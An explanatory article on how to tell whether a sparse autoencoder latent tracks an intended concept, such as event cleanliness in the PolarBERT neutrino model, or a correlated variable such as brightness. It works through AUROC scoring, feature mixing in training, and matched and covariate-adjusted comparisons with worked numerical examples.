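# Testing whether a sparse autoencoder latent tracks a concept or a correlated variable such as brightness

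## Sparse autoencoders, neutrino events and the meaning of brightness

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity with a few active features, called latents, from a much larger set called a dictionary. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a latent and name it accordingly, for example "legal terminology" in a language model or "low-noise events" in a physics model. The name is a hypothesis. If the intended concept is correlated with something simpler in the data, such as brightness, the latent's activity fits both descriptions and the name may be wrong.

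Detector physics is convenient for testing what a latent tracks because many candidate concepts are numbers that anyone can compute from the readout. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on PolarBERT, a neural network for data from the IceCube neutrino telescope. They tested whether each promising latent followed the quality of an event or some correlated property, especially the amount of light in it, and most of the candidates failed.

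### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A neural network turns each input into vectors of numbers, called activations. A single entry of an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries is usually hard to interpret because it helps represent several unrelated concepts. The standard explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the network represents more than $n$ features by storing them as overlapping directions in the activation space. If only a few features are active on any one input, it may be possible to disentangle them.

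The encoder half of the autoencoder computes $m$ numbers from the vector, with $m$ larger than $n$:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Here $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned weights, and $f$ sets most of the results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, and $z_j$ is the activation of latent $j$ on this input. The latent's firing rate is the share of inputs on which $z_j$ is above zero.

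Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most of the $z_j$ at zero. The older method minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues instead used BatchTopK, which keeps the $16B$ largest positive scores in a batch of $B$ events and sets the rest to zero. An event therefore has 16 active latents on average, though some have more and others fewer.

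This objective favors latents that help reconstruct activation vectors with few active latents, regardless of what they mean. When two quantities are correlated, one direction that mixes them may achieve this better than two separate ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the limiting case, in which two true features always occur together and no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Correlations in real data are weaker, so the difficulty of separating features depends on how strongly they are correlated.

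Good reconstruction does not show that a latent tracks the intended concept either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were common and most were rare, as in practice, the autoencoders explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of the four types, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them the most frequent ones. On a real language model, dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. So a latent can look interpretable even when the autoencoder has learned little.

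It is unclear how far this applies to the neutrino study. Its dictionary is only four times as large as the activation vector, compared with 32 times for Korznikov and colleagues, and it explains about 99.4 percent of the variance. Those conditions are less demanding, but explained variance measures only reconstruction, so the names of the latents still need separate evidence.

### IceCube, its pulses and PolarBERT

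IceCube monitors a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice with 5,160 light sensors on 86 vertical strings, at depths between 1,450 and 2,450 metres. The data here describe this original array, without the five strings added in 2025–26. A neutrino that interacts in the ice produces charged particles that emit faint light called Cherenkov radiation. Each sensor holds a photomultiplier tube, which turns single photons into measurable electrical signals. Software then breaks down the signals into pulses, each with an arrival time and a charge. Charge is measured in photoelectrons, and one photoelectron is roughly the signal from one detected photon.

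A sensor's full waveform is kept only if at least one neighbouring sensor on the same string also records a signal within a microsecond, as Bukhari, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) explain in *IceCube – Neutrinos in Deep Ice*. Otherwise, the electronics keep minimal information around the peak, and the resulting pulse is flagged as auxiliary. The rule is meant to deal with noise, since radioactive decays in the glass housing and spurious signals in the tube set off single sensors at random, whereas light from a particle tends to reach several. *The IceCube Data Acquisition System* (2008) puts isolated hits at about two orders of magnitude more likely to be noise than signal. But some isolated hits are real photons that reached only one sensor, as Kelley (2026) points out in *The IceCube Detector*, and Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also warn against treating the flag as a true noise label.

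*PolarBERT, a foundation model for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy, 2025) describes a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, that processes pulses instead of words. Each pulse becomes a vector that combines the identity of its sensor with its time, charge and auxiliary flag. An extra token at the front of the sequence, the CLS token, gathers information from all the pulses. In the first phase of training, the model was trained to predict hidden sensor identities and to estimate the logarithm of the event's total charge from the CLS token. In the second phase, it was trained to reconstruct the neutrino's direction.

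The designers chose the charge task to make the CLS token learn to collect information about the whole event, which means they trained brightness into the event summary on purpose. It would be surprising if a dictionary built on that summary contained nothing related to charge.

The version that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues studied has eight transformer blocks. The CLS token after the eighth block is a vector of 256 numbers that summarizes the event, and it is the only input to the small downstream networks that perform particular tasks. The researchers standardized each entry using its mean and standard deviation over the training events, then trained their autoencoders on the result. They chose the dictionary size and sparsity budget based on reconstruction and related diagnostics, without using physical labels.

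The reference dictionary has 1,024 latents, of which about 16 are active per event, so the average firing rate is about 1.6 percent. Individual rates vary widely, from 0.3 to 49 percent among the candidates listed in the study. Latent numbers such as "latent 640" apply only to the reference dictionary, because latents with similar roles have different numbers in a training run with a different random seed.

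All the events are simulated and come from a public machine-learning competition. *Public Kaggle Competition "IceCube – Neutrinos in Deep Ice"* (IceCube Collaboration, 2023) describes 138 million neutrino interactions. The organisers required each event to pass the simulated trigger and first filters but did not select further for quality, so the sample ranges from series of pure noise pulses to high-energy events that light up much of the detector. This wide range in quality makes it worth looking for "clean" and "noisy" inside the model.

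### Event classes and brightness

PolarBERT takes at most 127 pulses per event. When an event has more, the preprocessing keeps non-auxiliary pulses first and fills the remaining places with a random draw from the auxiliary ones. About 87 percent of events fit whole. On the pulses that enter the model, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues define two fractions:

$$f_{aux} = \frac{\text{number of auxiliary pulses}}{\text{number of pulses}}, \qquad q_{aux} = \frac{\text{charge in auxiliary pulses}}{\text{charge in all pulses}}$$

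$f_{aux}$ and $q_{aux}$ can differ a good deal. Suppose an event has 40 pulses, 38 of them auxiliary with one photoelectron each, while the other two carry 20 photoelectrons each. Then 95% of the pulses are suspect ($f_{aux} = 0.95$), but they carry only about half of the light ($q_{aux} = 38/78 \approx 0.49$).

Brightness means the total charge recorded in an event, in photoelectrons. It is a property of the recording and depends only loosely on the neutrino, because an energetic neutrino that interacts outside the array may leave little light in the sensors, and noise pulses add to the total. The classes combine the two fractions with brightness as follows.

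| Class | $f_{aux}$ | $q_{aux}$ | Total charge (photoelectrons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | below 0.05 | below 0.05 | any |
| Bright-clean | below 0.05 | below 0.05 | at least 160 |
| Dim-clean | below 0.05 | below 0.05 | at most 122.16 |
| Auxiliary-dominated | above 0.90 | above 0.80 | any |

The one exception is that the limit on $f_{aux}$ drops to 0.80 when the auxiliary-dominated class serves as the contrast for latent 640, the strongest clean-side latent. The definitions also leave gaps on purpose. Clean events with a charge between 122.16 and 160 belong to neither brightness subset, and an event with, say, half of its pulses auxiliary belongs to no class. A score for separating two classes therefore describes the extremes of the sample, and a latent that scores well may be much less informative about the events in between.

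### Scoring a latent with AUROC

Researchers commonly use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a latent separates two classes. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive event has a higher activation than a randomly drawn negative one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC is a rescaled Mann–Whitney U statistic, an equivalence that *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* sets out for species-distribution models.

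Ties matter here because a sparse latent is exactly zero on most inputs. For example, four clean events with activations 2.1, 0.6, 0 and 0 and five auxiliary-dominated events with activations 0.9, 0, 0, 0 and 0 form 20 pairs, with one event from each group.

- The clean event at 2.1 beats all five auxiliary-dominated events, for 5 points.
- The one at 0.6 loses to 0.9 and beats the other four, for 4 points.
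- Each clean event at zero loses to 0.9 and ties with four, for 2 points, so the two together add 4.

The sum is 13 and the AUROC is 13/20, or 0.65.

A latent that fires on few of the positives gets a low AUROC, even if it never fires on a negative. If it fires on a share $p$ of the positives and on no negatives, its AUROC is $p + (1-p)/2$, which is $(1+p)/2$. A latent that fires on one clean event in ten and on nothing else therefore gets 0.55. To reach 0.75, which Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues require of a primary candidate, a latent has to fire on at least half of the positives. Because AUROC can miss latents that are precise but rarely fire, the study also reports enrichment, which is how much more common the positive class is among a latent's highest activations than in the sample as a whole.

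### Discovery events and confirmation events

The study divides one million events into five non-overlapping sets. It uses 75 percent to train the autoencoder, 10 percent to check reconstruction, 7 percent to search for candidate latents (the discovery set), 6 percent to confirm them (the confirmation set), and 2 percent for experiments that alter the latents and observe the effect on a downstream network. The analyses use 69,632 of the discovery events and 59,648 of the confirmation events. Researchers pick a latent and choose its controls on the discovery set, then score it on the confirmation set without changing either choice.

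The separation guards against luck, because the best of 1,024 ranked latents will have an AUROC above 0.5 even if none of them carries any information. With 100 events in each class, the AUROC of an uninformative latent scatters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the highest of 1,024 would be near 0.63. With 5,000 in each class, the highest would be only about 0.52. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to produce a score of 0.75 in a sample of this size. Fresh events matter more for comparisons that use a small part of the data, and for ensuring that later choices are not judged on the same events used to make them.

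Testing a latent on fresh events cannot rule out that it tracks a correlated variable. If clean events are brighter than noisy ones in the discovery set, they will also be brighter in the confirmation set, so a latent that tracks only brightness will score well in both.

### Why noisy events are dim

*The IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2016) gives an average rate of 560 hits per second for a standard sensor, nearly all of them noise. Kelley describes a readout that runs from 4 microseconds before the trigger to 6 microseconds after it. Over those 10 microseconds, 5,160 sensors at that rate would produce about 29 hits, regardless of the neutrino. If these were the only auxiliary pulses, an event with eight non-auxiliary pulses would be 78 percent auxiliary, and one with a thousand would be under 3 percent. The true background must often be larger, since an auxiliary-dominated event has more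 than nine auxiliary pulses for every non-auxiliary one. Longer readout windows would add to it, as would real photons that reached only one sensor.

The limit of 127 pulses probably strengthens the link with brightness among clean events. If every event brings about 29 auxiliary pulses, an event that fits whole into the model's input is at least 23 percent auxiliary and cannot count as clean. The fraction falls below 5 percent only when about 121 non-auxiliary pulses displace most of the auxiliary ones from the input. At around one photoelectron per pulse, that is roughly 120 photoelectrons, close to the upper limit for a dim-clean event. These estimates use published noise rates, and the simulated events may differ, but they suggest that even the "dim" clean events are bright compared with the noisy ones.

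Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues report that auxiliary-dominated events in the sample are systematically dimmer. The correlation is so strong that they treat cleanliness and brightness as a single axis.

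## How a latent comes to look selective for the wrong variable

A latent can separate clean events from auxiliary-dominated ones without measuring event quality. This can happen because clean events are usually bright, so any latent that rises with brightness is higher for them. Training the autoencoder can also merge correlated features into a single latent.

### Correlated classes

Suppose a latent responds only to brightness and fires whenever the total charge exceeds some threshold. Suppose also that 80 percent of clean events and 10 percent of auxiliary-dominated events lie above the threshold. If we draw one event from each class, there are four possible outcomes:

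- Only the clean event fires the latent (72 percent of pairs, a full point each).
- Neither event does (18 percent, half a point).
- Both do (8 percent, half a point on average if neither class has the higher activations).
- Only the auxiliary-dominated event does (2 percent, no points).

The AUROC is 0.72 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.85, well above the 0.75 required of a primary candidate, even though the latent contains no information about auxiliary pulses beyond what can be inferred from brightness.

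If the activation rises steadily with charge and is never zero, the latent's AUROC equals that of charge, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A high AUROC for "clean" is therefore hard to interpret until we know the AUROC of brightness alone, which may also be very high in this sample.

Enrichment has the same weakness, because a brightness latent activates most strongly on the brightest events, and few of those are auxiliary-dominated. Inspecting the top events does not help much either, since a researcher will see plenty of light and few suspect pulses, and could reasonably name the latent after either one.

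A latent that fires on dim events looks like a noise detector and, conversely, one that responds only to a low auxiliary fraction looks like a brightness detector. Input length is another confound. If the estimated noise rates are right, nearly every clean event fills all 127 places in PolarBERT's input, so a latent that responded only to input length would also score well.

### Correlated features mixed in training

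Correlated classes would be a problem even with a perfect dictionary, but training can also produce an imperfect one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove this for a small case. Take two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with strength 1 when present, and an autoencoder with two latents, only one of which may fire on any input. $f_1$ occurs alone with probability $P_1$, and both occur together with probability $P_{12}$. The second latent points along $f_2$, and the first points along the mixture $\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2$. For $\alpha$ above one half, the expected squared error is

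$$E(\alpha) = \frac{P_1(1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12}(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

The first term comes from inputs that contain only $f_1$, which a mixed direction reproduces imperfectly. The second comes from inputs that contain both features, where a pure direction misses $f_2$. If $P_1$ and $P_{12}$ are both 0.4 and the remaining inputs are empty, the correct direction ($\alpha = 1$) has an error of 0.40, while a 60/40 mixture has an error of about 0.15.

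In this example the error falls to zero if the second latent can change too. One latent then points along $f_1$ and the other along $f_1 + f_2$, so each input needs only one of them, but no latent tracks $f_2$ on its own. If $f_1$ stood for brightness and $f_2$ for cleanliness, and clean events were always bright, the dictionary would contain a "bright" latent and a "bright and clean" latent but none for cleanliness alone.

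To see what happens in training, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activation vectors from five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was present in 40 percent of the inputs, so inputs contained two on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active latents per input recovered all five features.

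They then lowered the average number of active latents to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, so that any error would come from the training objective and not from a failure to find that solution. The four latents for the other features each acquired a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another's features. With a correlation of −0.4, the component of the first feature was negative. Without correlation, there was no mixing, and between −0.5 and 0.5, mixing increased with the strength of the correlation. Mixing also increased as the average number of active latents fell, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the true features.

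The absence of mixing at zero correlation is a little surprising, because the proof requires only that two features sometimes occur together, and independent features do. This is probably due to the decoder bias, a constant vector added to every reconstruction, which the proof leaves out. The bias can supply the average contribution of a missing feature, so a latent gains only from the part of that contribution that varies with its own feature. In an earlier experiment that fits this explanation, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025, *Feature Hedging*) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned the more common feature, and the bias absorbed the other at a strength of 0.2, exactly how often it occurred. The autoencoder in the neutrino study also has a decoder bias, so the strength of the correlation between features should matter there.

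A larger experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* used 50 features with random correlations, about 11 of them present in an average input. With an average of 11 active latents, the autoencoder learned the true features. With 18, it learned many of them but also some mixtures. With 5, mixing affected every latent. At that setting, the mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct one, so choosing by reconstruction error would favor the wrong dictionary. Raising the number of active latents from too low a value to 11 later in training did not fully fix the problem, but starting too high and lowering it did no harm.

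A dictionary that is too small has a similar effect. In another single-latent test, Chanin and colleagues made the second feature twice as common when the first was present. The latent picked up some of the second feature under a weak sparsity penalty but none under a strong one. When they reversed the correlation, the latent picked up a negative component of the second feature under either penalty. An autoencoder with a latent for each feature learned both correctly despite the correlation. In autoencoders trained on a real language model, this mixing of features decreased as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never disappeared, and it appeared to be worse for BatchTopK than for older autoencoders with a sparsity penalty.

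Correlation therefore does not make mixing inevitable, at least at the moderate strengths in these experiments. But in a real model, nobody knows how many features there are or how many are active at once. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tried averages of 8, 16 and 32 active latents. They rejected 8 because it reconstructed less well and used less of the dictionary, and 32 because it made the latents denser for only a marginal gain. Choosing 16 is a reasonable compromise between sparsity and reconstruction, but the toy experiments show that such a compromise can set the number too low. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also checked for redundancy among the decoder directions, which offers some protection, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that directions overlap more when latents share mixed-in features.

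These toy examples use only a few simple features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a more demanding test. They generated activations from 16,384 features with correlations, overlapping directions and a hierarchy in which some features can occur only when a broader one does. They then trained five types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, and none recovered the features perfectly. The type whose latents best matched the true features reconstructed the activations poorly.

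### Cleanliness and brightness in the neutrino dictionary

The dictionary that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues studied shows how widely a correlated pair of variables can spread. They divided the events into ten bins by $f_{aux}$, the fraction of pulses that are auxiliary, and computed each latent's mean activation in every bin. The auxiliary-monotonicity score is the Spearman correlation between these ten means and the bin centres. Spearman correlation uses only ranks. If $d_b$ is the difference between a bin's position and the rank of its mean activation, and no two means are equal, then

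$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_b d_b^2}{10\,(10^2-1)}$$

A score of +1 means that the mean activation rises from each bin to the next, and −1 means that it falls each time. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.85 in either direction, which allows some irregularity. For example, a latent whose mean rises through nine bins and then drops in the tenth to the sixth-lowest of the ten values still scores 0.88.

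On the clean side, 194 latents score −0.85 or lower, not counting latent 973, which the study treats separately, and on the auxiliary side, 135 score +0.85 or higher. Together they make up about a third of the dictionary. If the ten means were in random order, only one or two latents on each side would reach these thresholds, so chance cannot explain the two families.

These 329 latents do not necessarily track event quality, because brightness falls as the auxiliary fraction rises, so a latent that follows only brightness will also score close to −1. The score also ignores the size of the effect. With tens of thousands of events, the bin means are precise enough that a very weak dependence can produce a perfectly ordered profile. Only five of the 194 latents in the clean family fire on at least 5 percent of events. Only three latents passed the study's tests as individual measures of cleanliness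 or auxiliary activity: 640 and 1006 on the clean side, with 1006 only a secondary result, and 195 on the auxiliary side. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the dictionary spreads one continuous quality-brightness axis across many latents, and this seems right.

The mean activation of latent 973 rises with total charge, with a monotonicity score of 0.92 for charge. That curve alone would seem to justify naming the latent "brightness". Across individual events, however, the rank correlation between its activation and the charge is only 0.05. The upward trend in the averages is so small compared with the variation between events of similar charge that the activation barely predicts how bright a particular event is.

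Principal component analysis offers a partial check on whether the autoencoder created the combined axis or PolarBERT already contained it. It finds perpendicular directions in the activation space, ordered by how much the activations vary along them, without sparsity or a dictionary. The tenth direction, PC10, separates clean events with an AUROC of 0.846 on the confirmation set and auxiliary-dominated events with 0.847. This single direction does somewhat worse than the best latent on the clean contrast (latent 640, 0.911) and about as well as the best latent on the auxiliary contrast (latent 195, 0.840).

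PC10's two scores are probably close because both contrasts appear to compare nearly the same two groups of events, and a principal component can be read in either direction, so one that is high for clean events is low for auxiliary-dominated ones. A latent's activation is never negative, so an autoencoder needs at least two latents to cover both ends of such an axis, one that increases towards clean events and one that increases towards auxiliary-dominated ones. Finding a "clean" latent and an "auxiliary" latent is therefore weak evidence that the model has two separate concepts.

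Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues interpret the agreement between the two methods as evidence that the structure belongs to the representation itself. That is plausible, although both methods used the same correlated events. If PolarBERT does combine cleanliness and brightness, a better autoencoder might not separate them, and a mixed latent might accurately describe the model.

### Chance candidates

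Some latents look selective by chance. Ranking 1,024 latents by their association with a label means running 1,024 tests, and even if none of the latents carried any information, about ten would pass a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate. Each additional concept adds another 1,024 tests. With eight concepts and 100 events in each class, the highest AUROC among uninformative latents would be about 0.66.

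The scores of the leading candidates in the neutrino study barely changed between the discovery events and the confirmation events. Latent 640 went from 0.913 to 0.911, and latent 195 from 0.832 to 0.840. If they had ranked highest by chance, their scores should have fallen towards 0.5. Chance is a bigger risk for rare concepts and for latents that seldom fire, because a few events can determine the ranking.

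Statisticians have methods for limiting the share of false discoveries in such a search. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied one of them to a small language model, Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents and generated an artificial counterpart, or knockoff, for each. Knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real latents but have no connection of their own to the label. Enkhbayar then trained a classifier on both sets and kept the latents whose weights exceeded those of their knockoffs by a large enough margin. With a target of at most 10 percent false discoveries on average, 129 of the 512 remained.

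The result needs some caution because it comes from a single-author preprint with one model and one random seed. The knockoffs also assume normally distributed activations, a poor fit for latents that are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar treats the 383 unselected latents as noise or spurious correlations, but the method limits only false inclusions. A relevant latent may go unselected because there is too little data or because other latents carry the same information.

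Even a perfect correction of this kind would leave a brightness latent on the list of candidates for cleanliness, because the latent really is associated with the clean class.

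## Holding brightness fixed and holding the class fixed

Clean events are usually brighter than auxiliary-dominated ones, so a latent's raw AUROC for "clean" could come from either class or brightness. Researchers can separate the two by comparing clean and auxiliary-dominated events of the same brightness, and by comparing events of different brightness within the same class.

The matched comparison holds brightness fixed and lets the class vary. For events with a total charge close to $q$, it is

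$$M(q) = P(z_{clean} > z_{aux} \mid q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(z_{clean} = z_{aux} \mid q)$$

where $z_{clean}$ and $z_{aux}$ are the latent's activations on a random clean event and a random auxiliary-dominated event. This is the ordinary AUROC, restricted to pairs of events with about the same charge. If it stays well above 0.5, brightness cannot be the whole explanation for the raw score.

The within-class comparison holds the class fixed and lets brightness vary. For a class $c$, it is

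$$W(c) = P(z_{bright} > z_{dim} \mid c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(z_{bright} = z_{dim} \mid c)$$

Both events in a pair now belong to the same class, and the bright one counts as the positive case. A value near 0.5 means the latent does not separate bright events from dim ones within that class. A value well above 0.5 means the latent is higher for bright events, and a value well below 0.5 means it is higher for dim ones.

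A high score therefore means something different in each comparison, which is easy to miss because a higher AUROC is usually better. A latent that tracks only cleanliness should have a high $M$ and a $W$ near 0.5. A high $W$ shows that the latent depends on brightness, which supports a brightness label and counts against a pure cleanliness label.

### Four possible outcomes

| Matched comparison | Within-class comparison | What the latent tracks |
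|---|---|---|
| well above 0.5 | near 0.5 | the concept (cleanliness) |
| near 0.5 | far from 0.5 | the nuisance variable (brightness) |
| well above 0.5 | far from 0.5 | both |
| near 0.5 | near 0.5 | neither |

These outcomes are matters of degree, and sampling error makes them harder to tell apart. With 200 events in each group, the AUROC of an uninformative latent varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a matched score of 0.53 could easily be due to chance.

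If brightness were the only nuisance variable, it would be hard for a latent that separates the classes in the raw data to end up under "neither". Suppose a latent is either on or off, and it fires at the same rate for both classes at each brightness level and for bright and dim events within each class. It then fires at the same rate in all four groups, so its raw AUROC is 0.5 and it would never have become a candidate.

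A candidate classed as "neither" is therefore probably tracking a third variable that the matching also held fixed. Input length is a plausible example in the neutrino data. Matching on pulse count would remove the difference in length between the classes. Length may also vary little within the clean class, because nearly all clean events probably fill PolarBERT's 127 places. A latent that responded only to input length would then score about 0.5 in both comparisons.

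### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. There are 1,000 clean events, of which 800 are bright, and 1,000 auxiliary-dominated events, of which 200 are bright. Five latents fire at these rates, always with the same strength:

| Latent | Bright, clean (800) | Dim, clean (200) | Bright, auxiliary (200) | Dim, auxiliary (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| B | 74% | 74% | 26% | 26% |
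| C | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| E | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

For an on/off latent that fires on a share $p$ of the positive events and a share $r$ of the negative ones, counting ties as half gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - r}{2}$$

Latent A responds only to brightness. It fires on 740 of the 1,000 clean events (720 bright and 20 dim) and on 260 of the 1,000 auxiliary-dominated events (180 bright and 80 dim). Its raw AUROC is 0.5 + (0.74 − 0.26)/2 = 0.74. It fires on 90 percent of bright events in both classes and 10 percent of dim events in both classes, so the matched AUROC is 0.50 at either brightness. Within the clean class, its AUROC for separating bright events from dim ones is 0.5 + (0.90 − 0.10)/2 = 0.90.

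Latent B responds only to the class. It also fires on 740 clean events and 260 auxiliary-dominated ones, so its raw AUROC is again 0.74, and the raw comparison cannot distinguish it from A. But its matched AUROC is 0.74 at both brightness levels, and its within-class AUROC is 0.50.

Latent C needs an event to be both bright and clean. It fires on 740 clean events and 100 auxiliary-dominated ones, which gives a raw AUROC of 0.5 + (0.74 − 0.10)/2 = 0.82. The same formula gives the rest of the results:

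| Latent | Raw | Matched, bright events | Matched, dim events | Within clean | Within auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

C, D and E all depend on both variables, but in different ways. C detects a combination of the two, so it separates the classes very well among bright events and not at all among dim ones. Being bright and being clean each add 40 percentage points to D's firing rate. E fires more often on clean events and less often on bright ones. Because clean events are mostly bright, these two effects nearly cancel in the raw data, and E looks much weaker than it is. Matching can therefore raise a latent's score as well as lower it.

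A single matched score can hide the difference between C and D. If each clean or auxiliary-dominated event may be used only once, the data yield 200 bright pairs and 200 dim pairs. C then averages 0.70, the same as D, and their raw scores are also equal. But C's average depends on the mix of bright and dim events. It is 0.82 with the clean class's mix (80 percent bright) and 0.58 with the auxiliary-dominated class's mix (20 percent bright), while D scores 0.70 with any mix. Reporting matched scores at several brightness levels, as well as on average, is therefore worthwhile.

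### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

Medical statisticians have the same problem with diagnostic tests. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a blood marker used to screen for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older than men without it, and older men tend to have higher PSA levels whether or not they have cancer. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, point out that the raw accuracy of PSA overstates how well it detects cancer, because part of that accuracy is due to age. In the neutrino data, the latent corresponds to PSA, cleanliness to cancer, and brightness to age.

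An ROC curve plots the share of positive cases above a threshold against the share of negative cases above it, the false-positive rate, as the threshold moves. The raw curve applies the same threshold to everyone, so if the marker rises with age among healthy men, older men have a higher false-positive rate than younger ones.

The covariate-adjusted curve of Janes and Pepe uses a separate threshold for each value of the covariate, chosen so that the false-positive rate is the same everywhere. In the terms of the neutrino study, with clean events as the positive class, the curve at a false-positive rate $t$ is

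$$\text{AROC}(t) = \int \text{ROC}_q(t)\, dP_{clean}(q)$$

$\text{ROC}_q$ is the curve for events with charge $q$, and $P_{clean}$ is the distribution of charge among clean events. *ROCnReg* (Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio, 2020), which describes software for such analyses, defines a summary score as the area under this adjusted curve. That area equals the average of $M(q)$ over the charges of the clean events.

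The area is simple to estimate:

1. For each clean event, find the auxiliary-dominated events with similar charge.
2. Compute the share of them on which the latent has a lower activation, counting ties as half.
3. Average these shares over all the clean events.

Janes and Pepe assume a continuous marker. A latent that is usually zero is not continuous, but this pairwise average still works when ties count as half.

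For on/off latents and two brightness levels, there is an exact link between the raw score, the adjusted score and the within-class comparison. Let $s_{clean}$ and $s_{aux}$ be the shares of bright events in the two classes. Then

$$\text{raw} - \text{adjusted} = (s_{clean} - s_{aux})\,\bigl(W(aux) - 0.5\bigr)$$

In the invented example, the first factor is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For latent A, the difference is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which accounts for the whole drop from 0.74 to 0.50. The difference is 0.12 for D, −0.12 for E, and zero for B and C, since neither B nor C responds to brightness among auxiliary-dominated events.

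Brightness therefore inflates the raw score only if clean events are brighter and the latent rises with brightness within the auxiliary-dominated class. More generally, Janes and Pepe show that the raw and adjusted ROC curves coincide if the covariate does not affect the marker among the negative cases.

The matched comparison can therefore miss an effect of brightness. Latent C scores 0.82 both before and after adjustment, even though it barely fires on dim clean events. Fanjul-Hevia, Pardo-Fernández and González-Manteiga (2024) simulated a similar situation in *A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves*. The covariate had no effect on the marker among healthy patients, but among diseased patients it moved the marker from almost complete overlap with the healthy group to almost complete separation. The raw and adjusted curves were still identical.

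Their test detects differences between those two curves, so it would also miss C's dependence on brightness. Fanjul-Hevia and colleagues recommend relying on the raw curve only after showing separately that the covariate does not change how well the marker discriminates. For a latent, this means checking whether the matched AUROC varies with brightness. The within-clean comparison is also necessary because it directly measures the dependence that the adjusted average can miss.

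How much adjustment matters depends on the strength of the correlations. In one example, Janes and Pepe take a marker and a covariate that are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Both are 1.5 higher on average among the positive cases, and their correlation within each class is 0.9. The marker alone then has an AUROC of about 0.86. Among cases with the same covariate value, the average difference in the marker shrinks from 1.5 to 1.5 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.15 and its standard deviation to $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or about 0.44, which gives an adjusted AUROC of about 0.60. A latent this closely tied to brightness would separate the classes very well in the raw data but contain only a little information about cleanliness beyond brightness.

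### Matched samples and combined scores

There are two ways to score a matched sample, and they can give different results. One is to compute the AUROC separately at each brightness level and average the values. The other is to pool all the matched events and compute a single AUROC.

A latent might have an activation of 1 on dim auxiliary-dominated events, 2 on dim clean events, 3 on bright auxiliary-dominated events and 4 on bright clean events. At each brightness level, clean events have the higher activation, so the AUROC is 1. In a matched sample with equal numbers in the four groups, however, the AUROC over all the pairs is 0.75, because a quarter of them compare a dim clean event with a bright auxiliary-dominated event, which has the higher activation.

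Matching equalizes the brightness of the two classes as a whole, but the score still compares events of different brightness. Janes and Pepe's *Matching in studies of classification accuracy* therefore calls adjustment for the matching variables essential even after matching. The unadjusted score is usually too low, so skipping the adjustment is unlikely to make a latent that tracks only brightness appear to track the concept. With exact matching, such a latent scores 0.5 with or without adjustment. The more likely mistake is to reject a latent that tracks the concept but also varies with brightness.

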